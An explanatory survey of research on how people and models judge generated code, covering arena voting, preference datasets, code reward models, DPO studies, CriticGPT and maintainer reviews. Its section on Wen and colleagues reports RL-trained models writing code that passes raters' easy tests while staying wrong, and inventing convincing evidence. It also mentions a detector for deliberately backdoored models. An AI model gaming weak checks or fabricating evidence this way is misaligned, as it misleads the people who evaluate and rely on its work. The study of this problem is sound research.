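People often misjudge a program when they only read it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that runs programs before people judge them. A visitor asks for a program, and two unnamed models each write one. The site runs both and shows the results together, so that a faster model gains no advantage. The visitor can use the resulting web page or game, edit the code and run it again. They then vote for one program, call it a tie or mark both as bad.

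In five months the site collected about 14,000 conversations with ten models. The researchers kept 4,731 votes, all from cases where the conversation had at least two turns and the code had run. Many requests were for websites, games, diagrams or computer art. One person asked for a watery rose at night, and unit tests can't measure which of two programs draws that better.

The researchers then asked 15 language models to predict the votes, with and without the programs' output. The output could be text, a plot or a screenshot. Each model had to choose between the first program, the second and a tie, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

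| Judging model | Code only | Code and output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 44.2 | 46.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 |

Seeing the code's output helped 13 of the 15 models judge it more accurately. The best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, improved most on diagrams, where its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 76.5%. The two InternVL3 models got worse, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to instability when a model has to combine code with images.

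The best judge failed to predict a third of the votes. Some of those errors are probably unavoidable, because each vote records one person's taste. The judges also saw only the opening screen of a web page or game, while the voter could use it. All 15 judges were general-purpose models following a prompt, so a reward model trained on such votes might do better.

The improvement is good evidence that voters relied on what they saw on the screen. It is weaker evidence that running the code made their votes more *accurate*, because the researchers didn't have people vote on the same programs without running them. Voters who judge by the screen can also miss a lot. If two shopping sites look equally good, most visitors will never find out that one stores passwords in a text file.

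### Paying programmers to compare code

Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of 40,476 human comparisons of model answers, of which 8,857 concern code in 14 programming languages. Annotators for the code needed work experience in software engineering. Three to five of them compared each pair of answers on a six-point scale and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They were instructed to consider whether the code was correct, had enough comments and followed an established style. They could search the web but not use a language model.

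The annotators' agreement on code was high, with a weighted kappa of 0.90, but this figure overstates how often programmers agree. The researchers had already kept only the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart.

A reward model trained only on the code comparisons was poor at recognising correct code. It scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, where each question has one correct and one incorrect answer, so guessing would score 50%. A model trained only on science and mathematics comparisons scored 66.7%. The published scores vary in steps of about 2.4 points, which implies only about 42 questions, so the two models differ by about five questions.

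Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model did badly because such benchmarks measure only correctness, whereas their annotators also considered comments and style. Another of their results suggests that this difference doesn't fully explain the problem. RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, varies the length and formatting of its answers. The code-only model was right 94.0% of the time when the better answer was also the longer or more heavily formatted one, but only 52.2% of the time, close to guessing, when the worse answer was. The annotators may have cared about both correctness and presentation, but the reward model seems to have learned presentation much more easily.

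The code comparisons were more useful when combined with the other data. A reward model trained on the general, scientific and code comparisons together scored 69.3% on RM-Bench's code section, compared with 65.5% for the code-only model. The researchers used the combined reward model to train Llama 3.3 70B by reinforcement learning. This raised Llama's coding score on WildBench, where a language model grades answers to real users' requests, from 51.7 to 62.0. Training with an older reward model raised it only to 57.6.

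Better presentation may explain part of that gain too. The mixed reward model scored a short correct answer higher than a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but the rate fell to 59.8% when the incorrect answer was longer. None of the three benchmarks used to evaluate the trained policy runs its code, so the results don't measure how many more of its programs worked.

### Judging speed, memory, readability and security

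Paul and colleagues tested whether reward models can judge code by more than its correctness. Their benchmark has about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages, and each pair tests one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security.

Many of the pairs come from existing collections, such as fast and slow solutions to the same contest problem, and others come from GitHub commits. If a programmer changed a file to use less memory, the new version became the preferred answer and the old version the rejected one. Several language models checked that each commit had a single clear purpose, and a model then wrote a request that the code might have answered. The label comes from a programmer's decision to make the change and a project's decision to accept it, not from anyone ranking the pair for the benchmark. Those decisions are arguably better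 evidence of what programmers want than a paid rater's quick choice.

The researchers tested 45 existing reward models and six of their own, called Themis-RM. Guessing would be right half the time. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
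| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |

AceCodeRM, a model specialised for code, did no better than guessing on memory, readability and security. The researchers call existing models "largely unusable" on criteria such as efficiency and security. That is fair for many models but too harsh for the best general-purpose ones, such as Athene, which chose the more secure program 78% of the time.

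Even on correctness, most existing models did much worse on code from commits than on contest problems. Most also failed to distinguish a program that passes nearly all its tests from one that passes all of them. Reward models that write out a judgement did particularly badly. One with 14 billion parameters averaged 45% across the benchmark, which is worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to scores written as text being too coarse, since a judge may give both programs 4 out of 5 and so fail to pick the better one.

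Themis-RM was trained on about 350,000 pairs of code, many of them from the same kind of commits as the benchmark. Those commits came from different repositories and earlier dates to keep the two sets apart, but Themis-RM had still been trained on this type of question, and most of its rivals hadn't. Its lead was much smaller on a test of how well reward models find correct programs among 40 attempts at a contest problem. On that test, the 8-billion-parameter Themis-RM did about as well as CodeScaler, a code model of the same size trained for correctness.

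Training on one criterion carried over only partly to the others. An 8-billion-parameter version trained only on correctness scored 90.3% on correctness and 58.8% on speed. One trained only on speed scored 82.7% on speed and 74.9% on correctness. The version trained on all the criteria beat each of them on its own criterion, with 91.8% on correctness and 83.7% on speed. Telling the model which criterion to judge also helped. Merging five single-criterion models worked badly, probably because comparisons don't determine the scale of a reward model's scores, and the five had learned different scales.

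These experiments test only how well reward models choose between finished programs. Like other reward models, one that chooses accurately doesn't guarantee a better policy.

### Whether preference training improves code

Most research on preference training for code uses tests and tools instead of human rankings to build preference pairs. *Aligning with Human Coding Preferences for Improving Code Generation* (Yin, Ni and Yang, 2026) is an example, despite its title. The researchers collected solutions to contest problems from APPS, some written by people and others by three models with 32 to 34 billion parameters. They used these to train six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

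For correctness, they paired the programs that did best and worst on the tests. For security, they paired safe programs with versions to which they had added vulnerabilities. For "code smells" (signs of poor structure), they used a standard checking tool. For the other three criteria, they paired the programs that executed the fewest and most instructions, those with the fewest and most possible paths, and the shortest and longest programs.

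They predicted that SFT on the preferred programs would be enough for correctness, security and smells, where a program can be known to have no fault. For speed, simplicity and brevity, a better program than the preferred one may exist. There they expected DPO after SFT to help by shifting probability to programs outside the pairs. Their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, in per cent, were:

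| Measure | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved within five attempts | 20.8 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 25.8 |
| Secure answers | 70.2 | 86.8 | 71.9 | 86.4 |
| Passing programs without smells | 82.1 | 94.8 | 84.9 | 94.7 |
| Passing programs faster than the reference | 80.8 | 84.5 | 78.0 | 85.9 |
| Passing programs simpler than the reference | 30.0 | 96.2 | 63.2 | 97.6 |
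| Passing programs shorter than the reference | 43.3 | 94.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 |

SFT produced most of the improvement on every criterion. Adding DPO never increased the number of problems solved in the correctness tests and reduced it for five of the six models. It made passing programs shorter for all six models and faster for five, but usually by only a few points. DPO therefore did affect correctness differently from length and speed, but the difference was much smaller than the theory suggests.

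Yin and colleagues also propose training with both losses together. The SFT loss dominates while the model gives the preferred program a low probability, and the DPO loss dominates as that probability rises. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the share of passing programs that were faster than the reference to 90.8%, but the model solved fewer problems in the correctness tests than with SFT alone (24.8%).

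The researchers checked two of the measures against human judgement. Ten professional engineers compared 702 generated programs with reference solutions, and their judgements matched the tools' 94.6% of the time on complexity and 96.0% on brevity. But the researchers asked them which program was simpler or shorter, not which they would rather maintain, and the answers can differ. For example, Nvidia's annotators were told to value comments, which a measure of brevity that counts every token would presumably penalise.

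#### A study with less consistent results

Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned from programs it had generated. For correctness, the researchers paired a program that passed its tests with one that failed. For style, they used prompts aimed at qualities such as readability. They applied SFT first, then either DPO or BoNBoN, a related method that trains a model to imitate the best of several samples.

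The effect on correctness depended heavily on the starting model. The base version of Llama 3 8B solved 37.2% of HumanEval problems at first, 47.0% after SFT and 53.0% after DPO. The instruction-tuned version started at 61.0% and fell to 57.9%, then 56.1%. It still finished ahead of the base version, whose large gain mostly closed the gap between them. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder scored 85.4% both before and after training.

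The style results look more impressive as percentages than as scores. The paper highlights a 75% improvement for the base version of CodeLlama, but its score rose only from 0.48 to 0.84 on a ten-point scale, so the code was still very poor. The most useful gain was in tuned Llama 3, whose score fell from 5.42 to 5.15 after SFT, then rose to 6.53 after DPO. Tuned Qwen stayed at about 7.6. The researchers chose GPT-3.5 as the judge because it agreed best with a human annotator, but the two were within three points of each other only 85% of the time. The paper also gives conflicting figures, 51% and 15.8%, for the share of tuned models' correctness results that improved, so the individual scores are a safer guide than the summary figures.

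#### Why the two studies differ

They agree that DPO does little to make a model's code more correct when the model has already had plenty of supervised training. In Sivapiran and Uddin's experiments, DPO after SFT lowered the HumanEval scores of four of the five tuned models, usually by only a few problems.

The two recent studies disagree about SFT. It helped all six of Yin and colleagues' models solve more problems, but it helped some of Sivapiran and Uddin's tuned models and harmed others. The most likely reason is where the preferred programs came from. Yin's small models imitated people and much larger models, so the examples contained skills they lacked. Sivapiran and Uddin's models imitated programs they could already write, so the new information was mainly in the contrast between good and bad programs, which SFT does not use. PLUM's results, which also came from each model's own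 programs, fit this explanation. But the two studies also used different benchmarks and measured style differently, so the explanation needs a direct test.

Both found that training can change code style substantially when the starting model has room to improve, but tools and a language model judged the results. Only the Nvidia experiment trained a policy on programmers' stated preferences, and a language model graded that policy too.

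### How well people can check code

Human judgements help only if people notice the model's mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to win the approval of hurried raters makes its mistakes harder to find.

The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 7B to imitate correct solutions from APPS. They didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how their raters checked programs. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, mostly with simple inputs. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest of its problem's tests, and 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simpler if more of the model's own programs passed it. They then trained the model with PPO.

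Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, checked the results. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and didn't know whether the program came from before or after the training. They earned $9 for a confident correct verdict and $1 for a confident wrong one. The researchers sampled 250 problems and compared the students' verdicts with the full set of tests, about 34 per problem.

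After the model's training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct hardly rose. The students' error rate increased from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing at random. They approved 29.6% of incorrect programs before the training and 47.9% afterwards.

Approval can rise this much without any improvement in the code. Suppose 25 of 100 programs are correct and raters approve 20 of those. If they also approve 30% of the 75 wrong programs, they approve about 42 programs in total. If they approve 48% of the wrong ones, they approve 56. A developer who tracks approval would see a gain of nearly 14 percentage points, even though the share of approved programs that work fell from 47% to 36%.

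#### How the wrong programs got through

Before the training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, many passed all three to five of the student's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full tests. The original model's program failed at least one of the student's tests, though it passed 58.3% of the full tests.

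The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students relied more on testing. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Training made the model more likely to write programs that passed two easy tests, and some of those programs were wrong in cases that easy tests don't cover. All of this can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone.

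Laziness doesn't explain the students' errors. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

#### The same effect in answers to questions

Wen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on reading comprehension. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five English speakers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of such arguments, and another from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

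| | Programming | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 14.3 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| Raters' error rate before training | 31.3% | 42.9% | 40.8% |
| Raters' error rate after training | 45.7% | 58.5% | 48.2% |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 29.6% | 41.0% | 46.7% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 47.9% | 65.1% | 70.2% |

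With the specific reward, the raters did worse than chance. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained one's was more convincing, such as statistics that seemed to come from the passage. It also contradicted itself less often when arguing for wrong answers.

#### How far the result can be trusted

The programming experiment's main weakness is its simulated reward. Such a reward is closer to a poor set of tests than to ordinary RLHF, and earlier experiments had already shown that models exploit poor tests. A reward model trained on people's actual verdicts about code might have taught the policy a different behavior, such as writing reassuring comments.

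The researchers can reasonably defend their use of a simulated reward. Its correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one student and another and higher than the 0.49 between the students and the full tests, so it imitated a hurried rater fairly well. The question-answering experiments are a stronger defence, because their reward models had learned from real human judgements and the result was the same.

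The sample of raters was also small. Nine of the ten students made more errors after the training, but the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, compared with 0.003 for the question-answering experiments. The models were small even for 2024, and the programs were contest solutions, which are often hard to follow. A professional reviewing a change to familiar code, with no ten-minute limit, should do better.

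In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for correctness instead. Its programs improved, and its remaining errors misled people far less often, so the problem was the weak reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. This is encouraging for developers who have good tests, but less helpful for readability or security, where human judgment may be the best signal available.

The researchers also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger, but on this model it did little better than guessing.

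### Helping raters find bugs

If raters miss bugs, a second model can point them out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained such a model, called CriticGPT. It reads a question and an answer, quotes the parts of the answer that look wrong and explains the problem with each.

Training a critic requires programs with known bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They also recorded whether each critique was comprehensive and whether it included invented bugs or "nitpicks" (trivial complaints). The researchers kept these judgements separate because one critique can correctly describe a serious bug but also make a false claim, while another makes no errors but mentions only trivial points, and developers have to decide which to reward.

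CriticGPT caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. For naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's answers, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented bugs, which could lead a rater to reject good code. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented ones, so the combination is probably the best choice where false alarms are harmful.

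False alarms become a bigger problem as code improves. Suppose a critic flags 80% of buggy programs and 20% of correct ones. If 30 of 100 programs have bugs, it flags 24 buggy programs and 14 correct ones, so 63% of its warnings are right. If only 5 have bugs, it flags 4 buggy programs and 19 correct ones, so only 17% of its warnings are right. A rater may then reasonably begin to ignore the critic's warnings, including those about serious bugs.

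The inserted bugs also differ from those in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Contractors chose them to be subtle, but training had not selected them for getting past a rater. Wen and colleagues argue that researchers should test methods for helping raters on misleading errors that training has selected in this way, which most earlier work hadn't done.

Later critics can run code as well as read it. When OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, it said it had trained the model to review changes by exploring the whole project and running code and tests. It also reported that engineers found fewer incorrect comments in GPT-5-Codex's reviews than in GPT-5's. A warning that comes with a failing test is much easier for a person to check than an argument about what the code might do.

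A reward model can also write a critique before it scores an answer. Wang and colleagues trained one that reached 85.7% on JudgeBench's coding questions, compared with 66.7% for their standard reward model trained on the same comparisons. The critiques may not account for the whole difference, because the model that wrote them started from a different model, one trained to reason. It also needed more than a hundred times as much computation per answer, which the researchers consider impractical for reinforcement learning.

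### Whether maintainers would accept the code

An open-source project's maintainers are best placed to judge a change because they will have to maintain the code. In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a small study of 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. The researchers reviewed the changes that passed and judged that none could be merged as it stood. The main code often worked, but the changes lacked tests of their own or adequate documentation, or fell short of the project's standards for formatting and quality.

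METR followed this in March 2026 with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, in which maintainers reviewed agents' solutions to issues from their own projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. That estimate accounts for maintainers also rejecting some of the original human fixes under the same review. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better. The agents tested also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the change in response to the maintainer's comments and resubmit it.
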